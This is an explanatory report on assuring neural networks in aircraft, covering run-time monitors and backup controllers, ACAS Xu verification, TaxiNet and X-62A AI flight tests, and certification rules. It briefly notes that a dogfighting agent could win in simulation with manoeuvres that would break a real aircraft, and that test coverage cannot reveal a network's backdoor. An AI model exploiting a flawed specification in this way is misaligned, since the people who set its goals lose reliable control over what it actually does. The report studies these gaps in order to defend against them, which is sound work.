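The switching height has to depend on the descent rate. A monitor that always switched at 300 metres would always be too late, while one that always switched at 1,400 metres would be safe at these speeds but would stop the learned controller from flying low even in a gentle descent.

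Now suppose the monitor checks ten times a second. The aircraft is at 604 metres, descending at 50 metres per second, and the learned controller outputs a command to keep descending. If the aircraft followed that command, it would be at 599 metres a tenth of a second later, and the backup could not level it off above 299 metres. The monitor therefore rejects the command, and the backup levels the aircraft off at 304 metres.

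The guarantee holds only if the aircraft performs at least as well as assumed. If ice reduced the backup's deceleration from 5 to 4 metres per second squared, the same recovery would end at 241.5 metres, well below the floor. Engineers can allow for this by calculating the recovery for the worst performance they consider possible, but the monitor then switches to the backup earlier, which leaves the learned controller less room to operate.

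For a simple vehicle, engineers can work out the safe set in advance, as in the table. For a complicated one, the onboard computer can simulate the backup's manoeuvre at every step, although Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer predictions can be less accurate. With simulation, engineers can also use an unverified backup. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. In a case study, they proved that neural networks would prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

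Designers also have to decide when the learned controller gets control back. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the traditional design never returns control. They added a way to switch back and retrain the controller after a mistake. Switching back too soon can make control alternate rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out moving parts. Another kind of run-time assurance filters each command, making the smallest change that keeps the vehicle safe. Hobbs and colleagues report that this avoids the rapid alternation, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list rapid alternation as a drawback of such filters. Their design for mobile robots chooses among several backups, which enlarges the region where the learned controller can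 operate.

### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System works on the same principle, with a human pilot in place of the learned controller. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

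Hobbs and colleagues list the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because the system can't protect anyone if pilots switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. To find an acceptable moment to intervene, the developers had pilots fly towards the ground and recover when they felt they had to. The developers then counted an automatic recovery as acceptable if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

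### How few errors a monitor may miss

The altitude monitor compares a few measured quantities with a known limit. A monitor for a runway detector has to find errors in the detector's description of the world, and it will miss some. If the detector errs dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 percent of those errors, the remaining rate is

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per hour.

That is 10,000 times aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic failure condition. To meet that limit, the monitor must miss no more than one error in a million. The backup must be about as dependable, because catching an error does not help if the backup then fails.

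Testing such a monitor runs into the same problem as testing the whole system. By the rule of three, the monitor would have to catch three million errors in a row to show that it misses fewer than one in a million. At one error per 1,000 hours, those errors would take three billion hours to occur, as long as it would take to confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour directly. Testers can create errors artificially, for example by editing images, but the results apply only to similar errors.

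A monitor therefore helps most with very low failure rates when engineers can prove it correct, which requires a clear rule to prove it against. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) explains that a monitor can simply raise an alarm at unsafe behaviour if a safety specification exists. If developers have only sample data, the monitor has to use that data to predict whether the current input is safe.

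### Safety nets

If engineers know the right answer for every input, they can find a neural network's errors in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to aircraft collision avoidance. ACAS X, a new collision avoidance system, gets its advice from precomputed tables. A table-based version needs at least 4 gigabytes of memory, but a current flight management computer has about half a gigabyte. A neural network can imitate the tables in much less memory, but it gets some entries wrong.

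To build a safety net, the developers train the network on every entry, compare its answers with the table and copy the entries it gets wrong into a smaller table. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest entry. If that entry is in the smaller table, the system uses the stored answer. Otherwise, it uses the network's answer.

Christensen and colleagues tested simplified versions of the system for turning and climbing advice.

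| | Turning advice | Climbing and descending advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries in the original tables | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Entries in the safety net | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 megabytes | 1.4 megabytes |
| Memory for the safety net | 1.5 megabytes | 221.4 megabytes |

The combined system agrees with the original table at every entry, so a worse network only makes the safety net larger. The system needs to give only about one answer a second, and on a desktop processor each answer took less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

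The guarantee does not cover situations between table entries. The original system interpolates between neighbouring entries, but this one rounds to the nearest. If the 41 bearings in the turning tables are evenly spaced, they are 9 degrees apart, so an intruder 10,000 feet away could be nearly 800 feet to one side of the position the system uses. The researchers describe an earlier study in which a verifier proved agreement over continuous regions, but only for fixed speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

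The simplified tables are also much smaller than the real ones would be. The turning version assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Covering the full range of speeds and distances would take about 1.2 billion entries for each part of the problem, compared with about 54,000 here. Agreement with a table does not show that the table's advice is right or that the aircraft's position data are accurate.

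The method cannot protect a camera-based detector, because nobody can list the right answer for every image.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A common protection for image models is a detector that rejects inputs unlike the training data. It relies on the assumption that the model is right on familiar inputs and wrong on unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues tested this assumption in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) by simulating a perfect detector. They paired each of three collections of small images with nine sets of unfamiliar images, and used two network designs.

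When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector still let through more than 7 percent of the model's errors in most cases, because the model also made mistakes on familiar images. The detector did worse on changes such as blur and on adversarial attacks. Letting through only 7 percent of errors reduces their number about 14-fold, far short of a million-fold. The share let through would be higher for a vehicle that rarely meets unfamiliar inputs, because most of its errors would be on familiar ones, which the detector accepts.

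The perfect detector also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening the images lowered a classifier's accuracy from 93.7 to 80.4 percent, so rejecting all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every error.

Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how many of the model's errors they catch. One monitor rejected an image when the model's internal activity fell outside the range recorded for training images. On average, it caught 75 percent of errors, but the model had correctly classified about a third of the images it rejected. Leaving misclassified training images out of the reference data raised the share of errors caught to 77 percent.

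In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues combined several monitors for a runway detector. One compares the aircraft's position and angle with the declared approach limits, another compares image properties such as brightness with those of the training data, and another checks the network's internal activity.

The position monitor follows fixed rules, so engineers can verify it. However, the declared conditions also required clear daylight without fog, which the monitor could not check because the images came without weather records. The researchers found that only 64 percent of the training images in a public dataset met the approach limits, so a monitor that used the whole dataset as its reference would have treated some excluded approaches as familiar.

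In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) use a fixed mathematical test to check whether current conditions resemble those in past data. They exclude neural detectors because each would need its own training and assurance, and possibly its own operational design domain.

### Calibrated confidence and conformal prediction

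A monitor can also reject answers in which the model has low confidence. This works best if the confidence is calibrated, meaning the model is right 90 percent of the time when it reports 90 percent confidence. But Dario and colleagues note that neural networks are often too confident when they are wrong. Calibration is also measured on average, so a model can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident in fog.

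Conformal prediction gives a range of answers and limits how often the true answer falls outside it. Suppose a detector draws a box around the runway, and its developers have 99 labelled images not used in training. For each image, they measure how far the box would have to grow on every side to contain the whole runway. The 90th smallest of these distances is 12 pixels, so in use the system enlarges every box by 12 pixels on each side.

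The method requires the new image to be exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 images is equally likely. The new image's distance is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it is among the 90 smallest with a probability of at least 90 percent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the general guarantee as

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α,

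where X is the input, Y the true answer, C(X) the range and α the allowed miss rate. It does not depend on how good the network is, although a poor network needs wider ranges.

The method worked in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023). The original boxes fully contained only 10.6 percent of the signals that the detector found. The enlarged boxes contained 92.1 or 89.4 percent, depending on how they were enlarged, against a target of 90 percent. These figures exclude signals that the detector missed, so if it missed half of all signals, a 90 percent guarantee would cover only 45 percent of the total. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to runways and reported that it can improve reliability.

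The guarantee is an average over all inputs. If 95 percent of approaches are in clear weather and 5 percent are in fog, the box can contain the runway in 90 percent of all approaches while containing it in 94 percent of the clear ones and only 14 percent of the foggy ones. The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which can fail when the seasons change or an attacker chooses the image.

Conformal prediction is impractical for very low miss rates because, with fewer than 1/α − 1 labelled examples, where α is the miss rate, it has to include every possible answer. A miss rate of one in a million needs 999,999 examples, and one in a billion needs nearly a billion. The method is therefore better suited to setting safety margins than to ruling out rare catastrophes. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same mathematics to decide when to warn of danger at a miss rate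 the user chooses.

### Several models and different sensors

Three models can also vote, like the separately written programs, but this has the same weakness. If each is wrong on one image in 1,000, independent errors would make at least two wrong together about three times in a million. But if 5 percent of each model's errors have a cause that fools all three, these shared errors alone occur

0.05 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁵

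of the time, or 50 times in a million. Adding more models that share the weakness does not reduce this figure.

Models trained on the same data can fail together. If the training images contain no aircraft with folded wings, all three models may fail to recognise one on the runway. They can also learn the same shortcut or labelling mistake. A shared camera has a similar effect, because dirt on the lens or low sun degrades the image for every model.

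The same applies to a monitor. Suppose it catches nearly all of the detector's errors but misses those caused by glare, which disrupts both systems. If the detector makes an error once in 1,000 hours, and glare causes one in 1,000 of those errors, glare alone leads to undetected errors at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is 1,000 times the limit for catastrophic failures.

Using different kinds of sensor removes some of these shared causes. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) gives the example of a monitor that compares a distance from lidar with one from a stereo camera. This check relies on the two sensors not being misled in the same way by the same conditions, and dense fog can impair both. When the sensors disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong, so the vehicle needs a third source of information or an action that is safe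 in either case.

According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between a learned component and its monitor. Engineers must analyse failures that could affect both or spread from one to the other. If they show sufficient independence, they can treat the learned component as not safety-related, but the monitor must then meet the safety requirements that would have applied to that component.

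### When there is no simple fallback

Run-time assurance is most convincing for physical limits such as altitude, speed or distance. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying it does not become harder as the learned controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when the controller changes. This largely avoids the problem that retraining can change a network's behaviour unpredictably. Engineers have also flown learned policies with safety limits on the X-62A research jet.

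Many tasks have no simple safe fallback. A delivery robot can usually stop and an aeroplane can circle until it runs low on fuel, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. A drone making an emergency landing has to find ground without people on it, which may itself require a learned vision system. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) tested monitors for such a system and concluded that existing ones were not robust enough to ensure safety. Some monitors did well on individual measures but contributed little to the safety of the whole system.

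Needless switching is a problem even with a good fallback. If a monitor checks ten images a second and wrongly rejects one in 10,000, it raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the detector makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, that is 3,600 false alarms for every dangerous error. Requiring several rejections in a row before switching would reduce the number of false alarms, but in the altitude example each second of waiting uses up another 50 metres of altitude.

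Some safety rules also require the monitor to recognise the same things as the model. Radar can detect a solid object ahead without identifying it, so a simple monitor can keep a vehicle at a safe distance. But distance does not show whether a school bus has its red lights flashing or whether painted crosses mark a runway as closed. To enforce rules that depend on these signals, the monitor needs another source of information, such as a radio message from the bus or the airport, or its own image recognition system, which would have the same weaknesses as the one it checks.

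## Neural networks in aircraft: collision avoidance, taxiing and fighter flight tests

Engineers have tried neural networks in several aircraft functions, which allow different amounts of time to recover from a mistake. Inner-loop stabilisation moves the control surfaces many times a second to keep the aircraft steady and its responses predictable. Guidance chooses manoeuvres, such as a turn towards another aircraft. Perception interprets sensor readings. An advisory system recommends an action for a pilot or autopilot to carry out.

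| Function | Case | Output of the network | Way to recover from a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner-loop stabilisation | NASA's modified F-15 | Corrections to the flight control commands | Switch off the network |
| Guidance | X-62A and VENOM F-16 | Manoeuvres | Safety pilot takes control |
| Perception | TaxiNet | Position relative to the runway centreline | Brake |
| Advice | ACAS Xu | Recommended turn | Ignore the advice, if there is time |

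### Stabilising a damaged F-15

In early 2006 NASA began flight tests of a neural-network controller meant to help pilots fly an aircraft after unexpected damage. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes its design. A conventional controller calculated the control-surface movements from a simplified model of the aircraft, and three small networks, with 23 adjustable weights in total, added corrections for pitch, roll and yaw. Unlike most models in this field, the networks kept learning in flight. When the aircraft's response differed from the intended one by more than a threshold, the weights changed until the error shrank.

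NASA simulated two kinds of damage. In one, the small wings near the nose moved in a way that made the aircraft less stable, and the networks generally improved pitch control. In the other, the computer froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. A pitch command then had half its normal effect and also made the aircraft roll.

With the frozen stabilator, the networks made the aircraft harder to fly. Pilots in close formation rated its handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* (Burken, Hanson and colleagues) reports an average rating of 4 without the networks and 5 with them, and one pilot's rating went from 4 to 7. Two pilots are too few for a definitive rating, but the flight data also showed pilot-induced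 oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's movements and make them larger.

Burken and colleagues traced the problem to a feedback loop. One input to the networks came from the same error that drove their learning, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction. Delays of 50 to 63 milliseconds between the networks and the flight computer kept the error from disappearing, and the weight grew until the controller overreacted. The resulting oscillation increased the error, which made the weight grow faster. The designers had proved that the error and the weights would stay within bounds, but a bounded oscillation can still make an aircraft hard to fly.

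The designers had also set the learning thresholds from simulations of a healthy aircraft, and some thresholds were unsuitable for a damaged one. A revised controller without the troublesome input performed significantly better in flight than both the earlier version and the controller without networks. During the first tests, monitors in a separate processor and limits on the weights protected the aircraft. In a project summary, Bosworth reports that the monitors disengaged the system only after very aggressive pilot inputs.

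### ACAS Xu: 45 networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu is the drone version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system. Its designers calculated a score for each possible piece of advice in a very large number of situations and stored the scores in a table. An early version of the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it, and these needed less than 3 megabytes.

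The table has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advice. The researchers used nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, then trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five inputs and has 300 rectified linear units. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

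In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues tested ten properties of these networks. Each property was a rule about the scores over a whole region of inputs, so a proof covered every situation in that region. The first two rows of the table concern the same situation, in which the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

| Property | Networks checked | Proved | Refuted | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
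| "Clear of conflict" scores below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| No "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| No "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Six other properties, each checked on one network | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

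The proofs in the third and fourth rows matter most for safety, because "clear of conflict" in those situations could lead to a collision. The 35 refutations in the second row are less alarming, as they show that a network could rate flying straight on as the worst choice when the other aircraft was far away, which would cause a needless turn. The refuted property in the last row also concerned unnecessary manoeuvres. When the other aircraft was well separated in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network should have continued that advice or declared the aircraft clear, but it could recommend something else.

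All these properties concern a single piece of advice, but a collision usually depends on a series of advisories, because each turn changes the situation in which the system gives the next one. A closed-loop study therefore includes the motion of both aircraft. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) calculated every way an encounter could develop when the aircraft followed a network's advice. They proved that networks inspired by ACAS X were safe when the aircraft's movements stayed within stated limits, but encounters could become unsafe under wider limits.

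Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the original networks in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and another aircraft that flew straight. Even under these favourable conditions, they found encounters that ended in a collision. This is stronger evidence against the networks than the refutations in *Reluplex*, because the system exists to prevent collisions. It also shows that a network can satisfy many sensible rules about individual outputs and still fail at its task.

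Rounding on the onboard computer can also make a flying system behave differently from the one in the proofs. In *Verifying Low-Dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) proposed rounding the inputs to a fixed grid before they reach the network. Because there are so few inputs, engineers can run the network on every grid point, using the same software and arithmetic as the aircraft, and check each answer directly. However, the system then treats all situations that round to the same grid point as identical.

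The adopted standard for ACAS Xu, which the US aviation standards body RTCA published in 2020 as DO-386, specifies numerical tables rather than the networks. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes ACAS X as relying on precalculated data. The 45 networks have had far more influence as a test for verifiers than as a product. Bak and Tran found collisions with these networks, an early attempt at compression, so their results are not direct evidence about the tables in the standard.

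### TaxiNet: steering by camera

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system for steering an aircraft along a runway. Its neural network uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. The system is much harder to verify than ACAS Xu because its input is an image.

A persistent error is especially harmful in this arrangement. Suppose the aircraft is on the centreline, but a shadow shifts the network's position estimate 3 metres to the left. The controller steers right until the estimated offset is zero, which leaves the aircraft 3 metres right of the centreline. Random errors of the same size would largely cancel out as the aircraft rolled forward.

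Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for such failures in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System with VerifAI*. They ran the system in a flight simulator while varying the time of day, clouds, rain and the aircraft's starting position. Some combinations made the aircraft stray far from the centreline or leave the runway. These failures are examples of brittleness, because no attacker had altered the images. The researchers grouped the failures by likely cause, confirmed the causes with further simulations and retrained the network. This removed several kinds of failure and improved the system's overall performance, but it could only address conditions that the search had found.

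Other researchers put protections around the network. In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020) added several different monitors and a trusted backup, which kept the system safe in their demonstration even when the network had defects. Taxiing suits this approach because an aircraft on the ground can usually stop, and other sensors can check its position. In *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used checks on the network's behaviour to filter out suspect images. They also used the network's measured error rates to estimate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway, so the estimate depends on how well the test images represent real ones.

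Researchers can prove properties of a taxiing network if they replace the camera with a simpler image generator. In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a generator to produce the view from any position on the runway. They proved that the network would keep the aircraft on the runway and guide it towards the centre for every image the generator could produce. As with the generated road scenes in the verification competition, the proof does not cover a shadow or a wet surface that the generator never produces.

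### Fighter tests on the X-62A and the VENOM F-16

The most ambitious flights have involved the X-62A, also called VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and run experimental controllers. Developers trained its AI agents mostly by reinforcement learning in simulation. The table lists the main tests and the results that the US Air Force and its partners have released.

| Test | Date | Opponent or threat | Released result |
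|---|---|---|---|
| First AI flights | December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | 12 flights |
| Air Combat Evolution dogfights | 2023 | Crewed F-16s | Safety pilots never disengaged the AI in the dogfights; winners classified |
| Have Remy | Late 2025 | Simulated missile warning | Over 100 test points; no success rate |
| Have Heat | April 2026 | Crewed T-38 jet | 27 intercepts in eight flights; attempts not stated |
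| VENOM F-16 | Announced July 2026 | None described | AI controlled the aircraft in flight |

Air Combat Evolution (ACE) is a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) announced the first flights in which AI algorithms flew an F-16 against a crewed F-16 at close range. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The AI flew defensively at first, then in nose-to-nose engagements where the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (just over a second from meeting, if that was their closing speed).

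The agents had learned from billions of simulated engagements and consistently beat human pilots in simulation. However, the early simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The developers added one before live flights. Without it, an agent could win in simulation with manoeuvres that would break a real aircraft. More training would not have fixed this, because the flaw was in the specification.

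Have Remy, which Lockheed Martin announced in February 2026, tested whether AI could evade a simulated surface-to-air missile. Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026) reports that the aircraft received a simulated warning and manoeuvred without the pilot's help. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports over 100 test points (individual planned trials) and "robust sim-to-real transfer". The company does not define "robust" or give the share of trials in which the aircraft would have survived. The tests are better evidence that the aircraft flew as the simulator predicted than that it could evade a missile whose operators were trying to hit it.

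In April 2026 the Have Heat tests replaced simulated target data with data from a live infrared sensor. The sensor tracked a T-38, and an AI agent used the tracking data to fly the X-62A into position for an intercept. In the earlier dogfights, people had locked onto the targets while the AI flew, but this time the AI did both, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. The Air Force's own account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, confirms the tests but gives no count.

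*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that VISTA did not yet involve real-world sensors, contested environments or non-cooperative adversaries. Have Heat has since added a real sensor, but none of the announcements describes jamming, decoys or a target trying to exploit the AI.

The VENOM programme moves the work from a unique research jet to ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an AI agent had controlled one in flight over Florida. Engineers had automated its flight controls and sensors without changing the aircraft's core software, and the pilot aboard can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use the fleet to test several AI agents together, including in combat beyond visual range. Its programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

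### The safety pilot and the limits around the AI

The X-62A relies on "safety trips" and a safety pilot, rather than on its AI, to keep flights safe. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the trips monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. The safety trips date from the late 1990s, and the Air Force left them unchanged when it installed the AI. Bill Gray, chief test pilot of the Air Force Test Pilot School, said the trips let the school rate every AI flight test as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

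In *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) explain that experiments are limited to a smaller range of speeds, attitudes and loads than the aircraft can withstand, which gives the safety pilot room to recover. They planned a hypothetical formation flight in which a neural network would fly the X-62A or a Learjet. The protections would include a filter to prevent the aircraft from colliding or leaving the test area, the safety trips and the pilot. The flight would take place only in daylight and good visibility, above a minimum altitude and with no other traffic nearby. These conditions make the test safer but also exclude many situations in which a learned controller might fail.

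*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer filter designed to intervene less abruptly than a safety trip. As in the Simplex design, the onboard computer checks whether a backup manoeuvre could still keep the aircraft safe. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's according to a number λ, which ranges from 0 (full pilot control) to 1 (full backup control). For example, if the pilot commands the nose down at 4 degrees a second and the backup commands it up at 10, then at λ = 0.5 the combined command is 3 degrees a second upwards.

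The researchers flew the filter on the X-62A in 14 test scenarios over five flights. It enforced limits on altitude, area and g-forces, even when the human pilot deliberately tried to break them. But a neural network might issue commands in patterns that a test pilot would not think of. In principle, the filter's guarantee covers commands from any source if its model of the aircraft is accurate. In April 2026 the Air Force also tested improved safety rules on the X-62A with an AI agent from another company, though Kohler does not report how often the rules intervened.

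That number would be useful for all these tests. If the safety pilot never switches the AI agent off, that shows nothing alarmed the pilot, but a safety trip could still have acted first. If the agent came close to a limit on every flight, the safe result would be mostly due to the protections. The flights would be better evidence about the agent itself if it almost never came close.

### What 27 intercepts can show

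A count of successful intercepts isn't enough to estimate the failure rate without the number of attempts. If the AI attempted exactly 27 intercepts in April 2026 and all of them succeeded, the rule of three implies that the chance of failure on each attempt could still be as high as about 11 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If there were also three failures that Lockheed Martin did not mention, making 30 attempts, the chance of failure could be as high as about 24 percent at the same confidence level.

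The 11 percent figure also depends on each intercept being an independent trial. The 27 intercepts took place on eight flights in one month, against one type of aircraft and with one type of sensor. Intercepts on the same flight shared the weather, the software version and probably the target's pilot. If a fault would affect every intercept on a flight, the flights should be counted as the trials. The rule of three is too rough for so few trials, but by the exact formula behind it, eight flights without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 31 percent per flight.

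Neither figure estimates how often the AI would crash the aircraft. A failed intercept may mean only that the fighter ended up in a poor position, which matters in combat but need not endanger anyone in a test. The AI could also complete an intercept but pass dangerously close to the target. To estimate accident risk, engineers would need the number of hours flown under AI control and a record of every safety trip and pilot takeover.

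The flights do show, as simulation could not, that policies trained mostly in simulation could control a real fighter through demanding manoeuvres. One policy did so using live sensor data. The flights also support the strategy of putting a protected envelope around an unproven controller, since the Air Force could test new agents within months and has reported no accident in these programmes.

That strategy will have to change for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed fighters of which the Air Force expects to field more than a thousand in the next decade. The software can keep the automatic limits, but a safety trip on the X-62A gives control to a person in the cockpit. An uncrewed aircraft instead needs a backup controller that can take over, or a radio link to a remote pilot that can withstand enemy jamming.

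## Certification: what evidence regulators ask for

The X-62A is a research aircraft with a safety pilot on board, but before a manufacturer can put a neural network in an airliner, a civil regulator must certify the design, or approve it for public service. Regulators can't measure software failure rates near 10⁻⁹ per hour, so they judge software mainly by how its makers specified, wrote and checked it. This method works poorly for a trained network, and EASA and the FAA are still working out what to ask for instead.

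### From requirement to code to test

Avionics developers normally follow DO-178C, the current version of the industry's software guidelines. Engineers break the aircraft's requirements down into requirements for each program. Programmers record which requirement each part of the code serves, and testers write tests from the requirements rather than the code.

Suppose a requirement calls for a warning when the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 150 metres. The program contains one decision with two conditions, and the number of tests it needs depends on its design assurance level (DAL):

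- At level C, the tests must run every statement. One test, with the gear up at 100 metres, is enough.
- At level B, the decision must also come out both ways, which takes a second test.
- At level A, the tests must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. This takes three tests: gear up at 100 metres, gear down at 100 metres, and gear up at 200 metres.

Engineers call this structural coverage, and they use it partly to find code that no requirement calls for. If a programmer had left in a line that silenced the warning at night, tests written from the requirement would probably never run it. The coverage report would show that the line had not been run, and the developers would have to remove it or justify it.

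### Where a trained network breaks the chain

A trained network on board an aircraft consists of a program that multiplies and adds, and a long list of weights. The program is ordinary software, and developers can trace it to requirements. But the network's behaviour comes from the weights, and no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.031 rather than 0.029. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the US and European aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes the low-level design that the machine develops as "not directly traceable to functional needs".

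Test coverage also stops being useful. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100 percent coverage. If a network had learned to treat snow as evidence of a bear, or contained a backdoor, no unexecuted line of code would reveal it. The three engineers work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which have an interest in getting such systems approved, but this argument makes approval harder.

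A joint SAE and EUROCAE committee, formed in 2019, described these problems in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee concluded that traditional development assurance is not enough on its own.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

EASA proposes to fill the gap with learning assurance, which would require developers to show that they had found and corrected the errors in the learning process, and that the model met its requirements with "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". Generalisation means performing well on inputs not in the training data.

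Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and up again through tests of larger and larger parts. EASA's version adds a second V for the learning, so the whole looks like a W. For a runway detector, the work would go roughly as follows:

1. Engineers declare the operational design domain, such as the approach angles, distances, light and weather in which the detector must work. They also set its requirements, for example the largest allowed error in the runway's position.
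2. They collect and label images from those conditions and check that the data are accurate, complete and representative.
3. They train the model and record the data, settings and tools, so that an auditor can trace the finished model back to its origins.
4. They measure its performance, generalisation and robustness on images kept apart from training.
5. They fix the weights, convert the model for the onboard computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
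6. They test the detector on the aircraft's hardware and check the result against the original requirements.

The second step can require millions of images. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA wants evidence that the domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the domain into boxes and checking how much data each contains. Eight conditions with five ranges each produce 390,625 boxes, which would take about 7.8 million images at 20 per box. Four more conditions would raise the number of boxes to about 244 million. Many combinations never occur in flight, but the developers would have to justify leaving them out.

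In the fourth step, EASA asks for a quantified limit on how much worse the model could do on new inputs. Suppose the detector gets 100 of 10,000 independent test images wrong. With 95 percent confidence, its true error rate on images of that kind is below about 1.2 percent. This bound applies to the average error over the whole domain and holds only if the test images resemble those in service. Christensen and colleagues add that no finite test set can establish correct behaviour across a large input space, so EASA's objectives call for more than statistical testing. EASA commissioned a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find concrete ways of meeting those objectives.

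The fifth step guards against a simpler kind of error, introduced when a trained network is converted to run on an onboard processor. Developers train networks using precise arithmetic, but the onboard processor may store each weight as one of only 256 values. A model that passed every test before the conversion could give different answers afterwards. If the manufacturer later changes the processor, it has to work out which evidence still holds.

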